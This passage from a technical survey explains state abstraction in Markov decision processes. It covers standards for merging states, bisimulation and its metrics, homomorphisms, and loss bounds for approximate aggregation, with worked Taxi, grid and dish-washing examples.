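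Repeated decisions add another difficulty, because to average over the states in a cell, a planner needs to know how often the agent will be in each one. Dearden and Boutilier note that this frequency depends on the agent's policy, which is what the planner is trying to find. Their procedure avoids the problem for transitions by keeping enough variables that every state in a cell has the same chances of reaching the other cells.

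Joyce's result also depends on expected utility. Thoma and Weisberg examine Lara Buchak's rival theory, which lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes. They compare a certain \$1 million with a gamble that offers an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the coarse description, a version of Buchak's theory ranks the certain million higher, by 1 to 0.990. But a millionaire's life can still go well or badly. When Thoma and Weisberg allow for this by spreading the value of each prize over a bell curve, the same version ranks the gamble higher, by 0.900 to 0.887.

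Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, objects to the idea that there is a grand world for people to work towards, arguing that nobody can have coherent preferences covering everything they might care about. People construct their preferences for each decision with a particular goal in mind, and no small world captures everything relevant. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down.

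Kim's objection challenges the assumption that the finer values exist before anyone asks for them, not the arithmetic of averaging. It has some force, since Jones may have no settled view of what a convertible is worth to him in a rainy summer. In an MDP the finer values do exist, because the ground problem defines them. But the ground problem is usually a small world too. The 500 states of Taxi leave out fuel and traffic, so a merge that loses no value in that model could still leave a real taxi stranded.

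## Standards for treating two states as the same

Jong and Stone's test ignores the destination until the pickup because it is designed to preserve only the best action. Dearden and Boutilier's procedure keeps the destination even then, since its purpose is to produce a smaller model that still predicts what will happen. Li, Walsh and Littman order such standards by how much they preserve.

### The five standards

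Each standard is a condition on any two states that share a cell, here called $s_1$ and $s_2$. Walsh and colleagues list them from strictest to loosest:

1. Same one-step model. Every action $a$ gives both states the same expected reward and the same chance of reaching each cell $c$:
$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in c} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in c} P(s' \mid s_2,a).$$
2. Same action values under every policy. $Q^{\pi}(s_1,a) = Q^{\pi}(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$ that treats merged states alike.
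3. Same optimal action values. $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$.
4. Same best action and value. A single action is optimal in every state of the cell, and all those states have the same $V^*$.
5. Same best action. A single action is optimal in every state of the cell, whatever the states are worth.

An abstraction that meets one of these standards also meets all the looser ones.

The policy must treat merged states alike. Otherwise, it could act well after $s_1$ and badly after $s_2$, so even two states with the same one-step model would have different values.

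The two strictest standards are close but not identical. Suppose there is no discounting. In one state, every action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In another, every action gives no reward and leads to the first state. Both states have a value of 1 under any policy, so they can be grouped together if only values have to match. Their one-step models differ because only the first state gives an immediate reward.

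The one-step standard merges no two of Taxi's 500 states, because for any two, some sequence of moves leads to a Pickup or Putdown that succeeds in only one case. The looser standards do merge states, though different standards sometimes merge different ones.

### What the destination changes before pickup

Without discounting, the value of an action while the passenger waits is a sum of two parts:

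$$Q^*(s,a) = F(s,a) + W(p,d).$$

$F$ is the total reward up to and including the pickup if the taxi takes action $a$ and then fetches the passenger by the quickest route. $W$ is the value of the ride from the pickup point $p$ to the destination $d$. A ride of $\ell$ moves is worth $19 - \ell$, which is 20 for the delivery minus one point for each move and one for the Putdown. Green is 8 moves from Red and Yellow is 4, so the rides from Red are worth 11 and 15. Changing the destination from Green to Yellow therefore adds 4 to the value of every action and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

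The standard of equal $Q^*$ separates these two states because of the 4 points. It merges states only when the rides are equally long. For example, a passenger at Green is 8 moves from both Red and Yellow, so the states with those two destinations can share a cell until the pickup.

Cao and Zhou propose a standard that ignores a shift common to all actions. In its simplest form, two states can share a cell if the gap between any two actions is the same in both:

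$$Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_1,a') = Q^*(s_2,a) - Q^*(s_2,a').$$

They call the result a decision-centred abstraction. Their full definition applies to problems with a fixed number of steps, and the designer can choose which later policies to consider. In Taxi, $W$ cancels out of every gap, so all four destinations can share a cell while the passenger waits. Cao and Zhou cite research on hospital discharge with the same structure, in which a patient's priority depends on how much another day in hospital would change their risk of readmission, not on how high that risk is.

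Equal $Q^*$ implies equal gaps, and equal gaps imply a shared best action, so the gap standard is looser than requiring equal $Q^*$ and stricter than requiring a shared best action. Unlike the best action alone, the gaps show how much worse a wrong move is. From the centre square, for example, a wrong move earns 2 points less than the best one.

Neither the gap standard nor the standard of equal best action and value is stricter than the other, since each merges some states that the other separates. The table shows this with four pairs of Taxi states. In the first two pairs, the taxi can be on any square, as long as it is on the same square in both states.

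| Pair of states | Same $Q^*$ | Same gaps | Same best action and value | Same best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger waiting at Green, bound for Red or for Yellow | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Passenger waiting at Red, bound for Green or for Yellow | no | yes | no | yes |
| Passenger aboard: taxi on the centre square bound for Red, or one square north-west of it bound for Yellow | no | no | yes | yes |
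| Passenger aboard, bound for Yellow: taxi one square west of the centre, or one square north of that | no | no | no | yes |

In the third pair, both states are worth 15 and West is a best move in each. South is 2 points worse than West on the centre square but equally good on the other.

The gap standard merges destinations only when there is no discounting. With $\gamma < 1$, a detour on the way to the passenger also delays the ride, which lowers the return more when the ride is more valuable. The gaps then vary with the destination, even though the best move stays the same.

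Cao and Zhou estimate the gaps from past decisions. They subtract from each outcome the value predicted from the state alone, and from each action the probability that the decision maker would choose it. They then relate the two remainders with a regression that drops variables of little use.

### Bisimulation and how to compute it

A grouping of states that meets the one-step standard is called a bisimulation, a term from computer science. Rosas explains the term by saying that two such systems can simulate each other, so whatever happens in one can also happen in the other. Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation merges them, and the coarsest bisimulation merges all bisimilar states.

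Partition refinement, the algorithm behind Dean and Givan's model minimization, finds that coarsest grouping. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where a bisimulation can take account of the dishes and ignore the wallpaper. We can make a small decision problem out of this. A plate is caked, dirty or clean, and the wallpaper is striped or plain, which makes six states. There are two actions:

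- Scrub turns a caked plate into a dirty one, or a dirty plate into a clean one, with probability 0.8. Otherwise it changes nothing. It never pays.
- Stack pays 1 if the plate is clean and nothing if it isn't. The next plate is always caked.

At every step there is also a 1% chance that the wallpaper changes. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Group the states by their rewards. Stack pays 1 in the two clean states and nothing in the other four, so there are two cells, "clean" and "not clean".
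2. Within each cell, compare the chances of reaching every cell. From a dirty plate, Scrub reaches the clean cell with probability 0.8. From a caked plate, it can't get there in one step. Split the "not clean" cell into "dirty" and "caked".
3. Compare again, using the three new cells. Scrub takes either dirty state to "clean" with probability 0.8 and leaves it in "dirty" with probability 0.2. It takes either caked state to "dirty" with probability 0.8 and leaves it in "caked" with probability 0.2. A clean plate stays clean under Scrub, and Stack always leads to "caked". No cell contains a disagreement, so the algorithm stops.

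The algorithm reduces the six states to three and ignores differences in wallpaper, without solving for an optimal policy. Each round finds differences one step further from the reward, so the algorithm would need more rounds to tell ten levels of dirt apart.

Two cells are enough for choosing actions, because the robot should scrub any plate that isn't clean. A bisimulation still separates dirty plates from caked ones, since they differ in how soon the robot can expect its reward.

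Which states end up being treated as the same can depend on the initial grouping, as *Action Conditioned Bisimulation For GUI Agent Memory* (2026) shows for agents that operate software through its windows and menus. Suppose a toggle button opens a menu when it is closed and closes it when it is open. If a program starts with both states in one group and compares only transitions, the toggle always leads back to the same group, so the program never separates them. The agent then pools its experience of the two states, and the toggle gets a higher value than the action that would finish the task. The remedy is to label the states beforehand and allow only states with the same label to share a group.

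Such an agent has also tried only a few actions in each state, so the method compares two states only on the actions the agent has tried in both. If there are none, it keeps the states apart. The result therefore depends on how actions are named. If the agent identifies a click by the internal code of the element it clicked, no action recurs from one session to the next, and states from different sessions never merge.

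Many researchers equate bisimulation with the one-step standard, which Li, Walsh and Littman call model irrelevance. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, for example, describes model irrelevance as "precisely characterized as a bisimulation relation". In 2025, *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argued that model irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the reverse, so bisimulation can give coarser cells.

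The usual definitions of model-irrelevance abstraction and bisimilarity consist of the same two equations, but the two standards can differ when an abstraction meets the equations without being as coarse as possible. For instance, keeping all six dish states separate satisfies the one-step standard, although states that differ only in the wallpaper are bisimilar. Any two states that a model-irrelevance abstraction merges are bisimilar, but it need not merge every bisimilar pair.

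Preserving the one-step model is a demanding requirement, but it makes the abstract problem useful for more than choosing the next action. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) call the requirement "deliberately strong" in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that when an abstraction meets it, a wide range of properties, including values and safety conditions, carry over between the original problem and the abstract one.

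*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) applies bisimulation to world models, which agents learn from experience and use to predict what their actions will do. Its method compares states by the results of skills, which are longer courses of action, rather than by the results of single actions, as earlier work of this kind did.

### Matching actions as well as states

Some problems have a symmetry that none of these standards captures. In an empty 5-by-5 grid with the goal in the north-east corner, a square A in the top row and a square B in the rightmost column are mirror images if they are the same distance from the goal. But the only best move is East from A and North from B, so even the loosest of the five standards treats them as different.

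Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, match actions as well as states. A homomorphism from one MDP to a smaller one has two parts. A function $f$ sends each state to an abstract state, as before. For each state $s$, another function $g_s$ translates the actions available there into abstract actions. Together they must preserve rewards and transition probabilities:

$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a), \qquad P'(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s'' :\, f(s'') = f(s')} P(s'' \mid s,a).$$

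If $g_s$ left every action unchanged, these would be the conditions for a bisimulation. In the grid, $f$ merges each square with its reflection in the diagonal that runs from the south-west corner to the goal. The map $g_s$ leaves the moves unchanged on one side of the diagonal and swaps North with East and South with West on the other. This reduces the 25 squares to 15 cells, five of them on the diagonal. Without the swap, no two squares could share a cell.

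To act in the original grid, the agent translates each abstract action back. The abstract East means East at A and North at B. On the diagonal, North and East both count as the abstract East, so the agent can pick either, and Ravindran and Barto's rule gives each a probability of one half. They proved that translating an optimal policy of the smaller problem in this way gives an optimal policy of the original.

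The agent saves work when planning and learning, because anything it learns about A also applies to B. But it still needs to distinguish A from B when it moves, since the translation depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on.

Small differences can also break exact symmetry. If East succeeds with probability 0.9 and North with probability 0.8, A and B match only approximately, and the exact guarantee no longer holds.

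Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, relax the requirement differently, with a condition strictly weaker than the one for a homomorphism. Each of their abstract states stands for a fixed mixture of ground states, such as 70% one state and 30% another. When the agent takes a step from such a mixture, the result must again be a combination of the abstract states' mixtures. The value of an abstract state is then the weighted average of the values of the ground states in its mixture. Zhao and colleagues prove that if this condition holds for every policy of the original problem, the optimal policies of the original and abstract problems correspond.

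### Which standards are safe for planning and learning

An abstraction may allow an optimal policy without helping anyone find it. There are two common ways to look for one. A planner builds a smaller MDP whose states are the cells and solves that. A learner has no model and updates its estimates from experience. The standard learning method is Q-learning. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards

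$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s_{t+1}), a'),$$

the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next cell. The table combines the theorems that Walsh and colleagues report with Cao and Zhou's result for the gap standard.

| What merged states share | Planning with the cells | Q-learning with the cells |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
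| Action values under every policy | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| $Q^*$ | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | finds an optimal policy | may not converge unless the agent's behaviour is fixed, but its best-looking actions are optimal either way |
| Gaps between action values | can fail | can fail |
| Best action | can fail | can settle on a suboptimal policy |

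Why is sharing the best action and its value enough for planning? In the smaller problem, each cell's rewards and transition probabilities are averages over its states, with some positive weight $w(s)$ on each state. Suppose that every state in cell $c$ has the value $V_c$ and that one action is optimal in all of them. If we assign the value $V_c$ to each cell, the action values in the smaller problem are

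$$\bar{Q}(c,a) = \sum_{s \in c} w(s)\, Q^*(s,a).$$

No $Q^*(s,a)$ in the cell can exceed $V_c$, and for the shared best action each one equals $V_c$. The highest action value in the cell is therefore $V_c$, so these values satisfy the Bellman equation. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the planner will find these values. Another action can tie for best only if it is worth $V_c$ in every state of the cell, which makes it optimal in all of them.

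The argument doesn't require the current cell and action to determine the probabilities of the next cell, as the current state and action would in an MDP. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) proves a similar guarantee for agents that group entire histories of observations and actions, and extends it to cases where the values are only nearly equal.

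Q-learning has more trouble with this standard because an inferior action may have different values in different states of a cell. Its estimated value is an average that depends on how often the agent visits each state, so the estimate keeps changing if the agent keeps changing its behaviour. The best action has the same value in every state of the cell, so changes in how often the agent visits each state don't affect its estimate.

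If merged states share only a best action, the proof fails at the start because the cell has no single value. Jong and Stone show the consequences in an example with four states, described by two variables $X$ and $Y$, and two actions, here called Left and Right. The agent starts with $X = 0$. Its first action takes it to one of two states with $X = 1$, here called rich and poor, which differ only in $Y$. Its second action ends the episode.

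| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$, either value of $Y$ | pays 0, leads to rich | pays 1, leads to poor |
| $X = 1$, rich | pays 3 | pays 3 |
| $X = 1$, poor | pays 0 | pays 1 |

Going Left first earns a total of 3, while going Right first earns at most 2. An agent can act optimally without looking at $Y$ by going Left when $X = 0$ and Right when $X = 1$. $Y$ is therefore policy-irrelevant in every state by Jong and Stone's definition.

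Without $Y$, the agent treats rich and poor as a single cell and learns some value $v$ for it. At $X = 0$, Left then appears to be worth $0 + v$ and Right $1 + v$. Right looks better by 1 whatever $v$ is, so even with more experience the agent goes Right and earns 2 instead of 3. Rich and poor share a best action, but they are worth 3 and 1, and the agent needs that difference to choose correctly one step earlier.

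Jong and Stone credit Andrew McCallum's 1995 dissertation on reinforcement learning with the general point that the distinctions between states that are enough to express an optimal policy may not be enough to learn it.

A small change to the example shows why equal gaps aren't enough either. If Left gives a reward of 2 in the rich state, where Right still gives 3, then Right is better by exactly 1 in both rich and poor, so the gap standard merges them. At $X = 0$ the agent makes the same mistake as before and again earns 2 instead of 3. Cao and Zhou avoid this problem because they estimate future values from the full state and use the abstraction only for the gaps, rather than solving a smaller MDP made of cells.

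Another approach is to compare whole policies by the reward they actually earn. The original example has four ways to assign an action to each value of $X$. The two that begin with Left earn 3, Right followed by Right earns 2, and Right followed by Left earns 1, so trying all four would reveal the best choice. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly among policies may still work when an abstraction preserves only the best action. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of cells, so trying them all is practical only in tiny problems.

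### An abstraction that the agent can decline

Jong and Stone's own repair keeps the full state and adds the abstraction as an extra action, called an option, that can last several steps. Each option has a policy that ignores certain variables, and the agent can start it only where those variables seem irrelevant. The option ends when the agent leaves that region, and it has a 1% chance of ending at each step inside the region so that the agent can escape a bad abstraction.

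The agent learns the option's policy in the smaller state space. When the option ends, its learner receives a bonus equal to the agent's current estimate of the full state's value. Meanwhile, the agent keeps learning the values of its ordinary actions using all the state variables, and chooses between those actions and the option.

In the four-state example, an option that ignores $Y$ would cover every state. Its policy would still go Right at $X = 0$, for a total of 2, but the agent would learn that the ordinary action Left is worth 3 there and choose it over the option. In Taxi, an option that ignores the destination before the pickup is worth using because its policy has fewer states to learn about.

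This protects the agent against errors in deciding where a variable is irrelevant and against the failure that McCallum identified. However, the agent still keeps the large table of values, and it has an additional choice to evaluate wherever it can start an option.

Dietterich's MAXQ method also uses state abstraction within longer actions. It divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, each with its own values, and has five conditions under which a subtask can safely use a reduced state. Under two of these conditions, the structure of the hierarchy determines certain values, so the agent doesn't need to store them.

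### Color and Counter

Walsh and colleagues compare three of the standards on a small grid world whose states have coordinates X and Y, plus a Color and a Counter that each run from 0 to $d-1$. Two actions are available everywhere. ColorUp raises Color by one, returning to 0 after $d-1$, and has a penalty one point greater than the current Color. CounterUp does the same to Counter, but its penalty is always one point. The table shows which variables each standard keeps and how the number of states grows with $d$.

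| Standard | Variables kept | Growth in the number of states |
|---|---|---|
| No merging | X, Y, Color, Counter | proportional to $d^2$ |
| Same $Q^*$ | X, Y, Color | proportional to $d$ |
| Same best action and value | X, Y | constant |
| Same best action | X | constant |

With $d = 100$, each square of the grid corresponds to 10,000 states if the agent merges none, 100 if it merges states with equal $Q^*$, and one if it keeps only X and Y.

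Counter affects neither the rewards nor the other variables, so even a bisimulation could drop it. Color changes the cost of ColorUp and therefore one of the action values. But ColorUp is never optimal, so Color affects neither the best action nor its value. Y affects how much reward the agent can still collect but not which action is best. If Y is dropped too, planning with X alone produces a policy that is suboptimal in the original problem.

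The example illustrates a method for carrying an abstraction from practice problems to new ones. Walsh and colleagues solve a set of practice problems, apply one of the standards to each and record which variables that problem needs. In a new problem, the agent plans or learns using only the variables that at least one practice problem needed. Color and Counter can have more values in the new problem than in practice, so ignoring them could save the agent far more work than it took to learn to ignore them.

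The measure of benefit is the time needed to solve a new problem from scratch divided by the time needed with the abstraction. This ratio is at least 1 for equal $Q^*$ and for equal best action and value. With X alone, it is zero because the planner never reaches an optimal policy, however small the problem. Of the standards considered, equal best action and value gives the smallest models that still guarantee optimal planning.

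These guarantees assume many practice problems. If there are only a few, or if the new problem is unusual, the variables the method keeps may not be enough. Like Dearden and Boutilier's procedure, the method also has to either keep a variable in all states or drop it in all of them.

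## The cost of merging states that are only nearly alike

Exact standards do not tolerate small differences. In the dish-washing problem, suppose Scrub worked with probability 0.8 under striped wallpaper and 0.799 under plain. A bisimulation would have to keep all six states apart, although the difference would barely affect the robot's performance. Requiring equal $Q^*$ can be just as unhelpful. In the random problem from Abel and colleagues, none of the 100 states merge under that requirement.

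A designer who wants fewer cells in such a problem has to merge states that are only nearly alike, and needs to know how much reward merging them could lose.

### Merging action values within ε

Abel and colleagues replace equality with closeness. Two states can share a cell if, for every action $a$,

$$|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ restores the requirement that merged states have equal $Q^*$. Closeness is not transitive, since a state can be within $\varepsilon$ of two others that are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore allows many different groupings.

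As with the exact standards, the planner solves a smaller MDP in which each cell averages over its states. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The value loss in any state is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The planner's action values are nearly right. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in any of them. Averaging over the states in a cell adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The values of the next cells are wrong by at most $\delta$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\delta$. So $\delta \le \varepsilon + \gamma\delta$, which means that $\delta \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
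2. The chosen action is nearly the best one. At worst, the planner overrates the action it chooses by $\delta$ and underrates the best action by $\delta$. The chosen action is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse, if the agent acts optimally afterwards.
3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step. The discounted sum of these losses is $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots)$, which equals the bound.

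With $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent can earn at most 20. Merging states within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a loss bound of 8. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.025, the bound is at least 20, so it rules out no possible loss. A more patient agent needs a smaller $\varepsilon$ for the bound to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it can earn up to 100, and the bound already reaches 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.005$.

Step 2 also shows that merging causes no loss if, in every state, the second-best action is worse than the best by more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.4 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, because the planner's errors are then too small to change its choice. This difference between the two actions is called the action gap. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* uses it to help explain why the loss depends on how a designer turns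 the policy for the cells back into a policy for the original states. Of the two methods it compares, "smart" refinement has a strictly better guarantee than "naive" refinement and did better on randomly generated problems.

### Merging states with nearly equal models

Abel and colleagues' test for planners that don't yet know $Q^*$ lets merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in their rewards and in their chances of reaching each cell, whatever the action. The bound on the value loss is much looser:

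$$\frac{2\varepsilon + 2\gamma\varepsilon(|S|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of ground states. With 100 states and $\gamma = 0.95$, it says nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.000013.

The bound grows with the number of states because the test compares the probability of reaching each cell separately, and small differences add up. Suppose an action leads from one state to 50 cells with probability 0.02 each, and from another state to 50 different cells with the same probabilities. The two states never lead to the same cell, yet they could count as nearly equal with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, because no single probability differs by more than 0.02.

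Later work tightened the bound. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) replaced the number of ground states with the number of cells, and describes its proof as the first complete one. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) also counts cells, written $|\bar S|$, and has one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ fewer:

$$\frac{2\varepsilon + 2\gamma\varepsilon(|\bar S|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

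If the 100 states form 10 cells, this bound is informative up to about $\varepsilon = 0.0026$, which is 200 times as far.

The count disappears altogether if the test adds up the differences over all the cells. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, do this for problems that last a fixed number of steps $H$. Let $\eta_R$ be the largest difference in reward between two merged states, and $\eta_P$ the largest total difference in their transition probabilities. Up to a constant factor, the loss per episode is at most

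$$H\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\eta_P.$$

In the example with two sets of 50 cells, $\eta_P$ is 2, its maximum, so this measure does reflect that the two states have nothing in common. The square of $H$ remains because a wrong transition can happen at any step and affects all the rewards after it. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in the worst case no agent acting through the abstraction can avoid a loss of this order.

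### What happened in five test problems

Abel and colleagues measured the actual loss from merging on $Q^*$ in five problems, all with $\gamma = 0.95$. They solved each problem, went through its states in random order and grouped those that satisfied the test into cells. They then solved the smaller problem, weighting the states in each cell equally. Because the cells depend on the order, they repeated this 20 or 200 times for each value of $\varepsilon$.

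| Problem | Set-up | Trials | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| NChain | Ten states in a row. Going back to the start pays 0.2 and reaching the far end pays 1. Each action has the opposite effect with probability 0.2. | 20 | fewer states, no loss |
| Upworld | A grid of 10 rows and 4 columns, where "up" is always optimal | 20 | 40 states can become 10 without loss, even at $\varepsilon = 0$ |
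| Minefield | A grid of the same size. Moving up in the top row pays 1, entering one of five mines pays nothing and other moves pay 0.2. | 20 | fewer states, almost no loss |
| Taxi | Deliver a passenger | 200 | no loss up to about $\varepsilon = 0.025$, then a sharp fall in value |
| Random | 100 states and three actions. Each action leads to one of two randomly chosen states with equal probability. | 200 | the number of states and the value both decline smoothly |

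In Taxi, the number of states hardly changed until $\varepsilon$ reached 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025 it fell with no loss of value, but beyond 0.025 the value collapsed. Abel and colleagues explain that Taxi has a goal, and an agent that can't make a distinction it needs to reach that goal earns no reward for getting close. The random problem has many near-optimal policies, so an agent that can no longer follow the best one can still follow a good one.

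A corridor shows how suddenly the loss can appear. The goal is in the middle, 15 steps from either end, and reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. At the western end, East is worth 0.488 and West, which runs into the wall, is worth 0.463. At the eastern end the two values are swapped, so each action's value differs by only 0.024 between the ends. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ no two squares can share a cell, and the agent loses nothing. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$ the two ends can share a cell, and whichever move the agent picks for it, the agent will push against the wall forever at one end and lose the whole 0.488.

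The experiments recorded the value only from each problem's starting state, so they could miss losses when starting from other states. They also cover only merging on $Q^*$. Abel and colleagues justify this choice by showing that their other tests for merging states reduce to that one.

### How pessimistic the bounds are

In the corridor, the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.025$ allows a loss of 20, although the agent can never earn more than 1. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, showed that in a closely related setting, removing one of the factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the bound requires changing how the planner weights the merged states.

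Van Roy's agent stores one value per cell, but it sees its actual state and looks one step ahead from there. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest possible error when a single value per cell stands in for $V^*$, which is half the widest spread of $V^*$ within a cell. The value loss is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the values in each cell are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the bound on the loss becomes Abel and colleagues' bound multiplied by $\gamma$. Van Roy proved that the loss can come arbitrarily close to this bound if the planner gives all the states in a cell equal weight.

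The proof uses an example with two cells, A and B. Each contains one permanent state, where the agent spends nearly all its time, and many temporary states that it visits only after rare random resets. The temporary states in A give a reward of −1 and lead to A's permanent state, which gives a reward of 0. The temporary states in B give a reward of +1 and lead to B's permanent state. There the agent should move to A's permanent state, because moving gives a reward of 0 and staying gives a negative reward.

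With equal weights, the temporary states dominate the averages. The planner treats A as giving a reward of −1 at every step and B as giving +1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it values them at about −20 and +20, so the agent will accept any fee below 38, at every step, to stay in B. Its total loss can approach 760, the maximum the bound allows for $\Delta = 0.5$.

If the planner now weights each state by how often the agent visits it, the temporary states hardly count, both cells look worth about zero, and the agent moves to A. Van Roy proved that, with these weights, the loss averaged over the states that the agent visits is at most $2\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is 19 in the example, smaller by a factor of 40. It limits only the average, so the loss at a rarely visited state could still be far larger.

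Finding these weights is circular, since they depend on the policy and the policy depends on them. A solution may not exist unless the agent sometimes explores by acting at random, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one. But temporal-difference learning uses these weights automatically, because it updates its estimates from the states the agent visits. If a version with exploration converges, the better bound applies, with a small allowance for the exploration.

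Weighting by visits is less safe for an agent that sees only its cell when it acts. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives an example with two states, here called low and high, for an agent that cares only about its next reward:

| Action | Pays in low | Pays in high | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6 | 1 | always low |
| Second | 0 | 1/2 | low or high with equal probability |

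The first action is better in both states. But an agent that always takes it is always in the low state and earns 1/6 per step, while an agent that always takes the second action earns 1/4 on average. If the two states share a cell, a planner that weights them by visits picks the second action, while one that weights them equally correctly picks the first.

Hutter's main result is more encouraging. The bound $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ still holds when the cells don't form an MDP, so the next cell may depend on which state in the cell the agent is in, or even on its whole history. Only the action values have to be close. (The short argument in step 1 above is essentially Hutter's, whereas Abel and colleagues use a longer induction.)

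In another of his examples, with $\gamma = 0.5$, one state gives a reward of 1/6 and leads with equal probability to a cell worth 2/3 or a cell worth 4/3. Another state gives no reward and always leads to the cell worth 4/3. Both states are worth 2/3, so merging them loses no value, but a test that compares models would reject the merge because their models are very different.

Hutter also used the bound to limit the number of cells. If we round every action value down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$ and merge the states whose rounded values agree, a problem with $m$ actions needs at most

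$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^m$$

cells for a value loss of at most $\varepsilon'$, however many states it has. The limit is too large to be of direct practical use. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a permitted loss of 1 out of 20, it is 576 million cells. Merging states that share a best action and have nearly the same $V^*$ would need far fewer, because the number of cells would grow only in proportion to $m$. However, Hutter could prove that this is safe only when the values are exactly equal, and left the approximate case as an open problem.

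### Turning sameness into a distance

The near-equal-model test compares the chances of reaching each cell, but it ignores how similar the cells are. A small chance of ending up in a slightly worse state counts as much as the same chance of disaster. Bisimulation metrics, which Rosas traces to Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup in 2004, take this into account by giving every pair of states a distance:

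$$d(s,t) = \max_a \left\{ |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \right\}.$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of transition probabilities. It is the smallest total distance that probability must move to turn one set into the other, where moving a unit of probability from state $u$ to state $v$ counts as $d(u,v)$. Moving probability between similar states therefore adds little to $W_d$.

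The definition has $d$ on both sides, as the Bellman equation does with $Q^*$. We can solve it the same way, by starting with all distances at zero and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Two states end up at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

In the original dish-washing problem with $\gamma = 0.95$, states that differ only in their wallpaper are at distance 0. A clean plate is at distance 1 from a dirty one, because Stack gives a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Dirty and caked plates differ only under Scrub, which improves either by one level with probability 0.8. The most efficient way to turn the dirty plate's probabilities into the caked plate's is to move 0.6 from "clean" to "dirty" and 0.2 from "clean" to "caked". Each unit travels a distance of 1, for a total of 0.8, so the distance between dirty and caked is $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$.

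The action values of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states. If a designer merges only states within $\varepsilon$ of each other on this metric, Abel and colleagues' bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ applies, regardless of the number of states. The distance can overstate the difference in value, though. Dirty and caked plates are worth about 5.73 and 5.38, a difference of 0.35, which is less than half the distance of 0.76 between them.

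A related metric compares each action with its closest counterpart in the other state, as a homomorphism does, so the distance between mirror-image squares of the empty grid is zero.

### Choosing an abstraction for a given number of bits

A distance measures how much a merge distorts the problem, but it doesn't determine which merges to make. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, frames this choice as finding the description with the least distortion for a given number of bits. If an abstraction sorts equally common states into eight cells of equal size, its output carries three bits about the state.

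Earlier work, including Abel's, applied this idea to the decisions of an expert whom the agent imitates. Rosas uses a bisimulation metric as the distortion and compresses actions as well as states. An encoder $\nu$ assigns each state-action pair to an abstract pair, possibly at random, and a decoder $g$ picks one original pair to represent each abstract pair. The method looks for the $\nu$ and $g$ that minimize

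$$I(\bar S; S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) + \beta\, \bar\Delta.$$

The first term is the number of bits that the abstract state $\bar S$ carries about the original state $S$. The second is the number of further bits that the abstract action $\bar A$ carries about the original pair once $\bar S$ is known. $\bar\Delta$ is the average distance between a pair and its representative. Increasing $\beta$ puts more weight on accuracy relative to compression and gives a finer abstraction. $\lambda$ sets the weight of action bits relative to state bits. In the experiments $\lambda = 1$, so all bits count equally.

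With $\lambda = 1$, a simplified solver alternates between three calculations:

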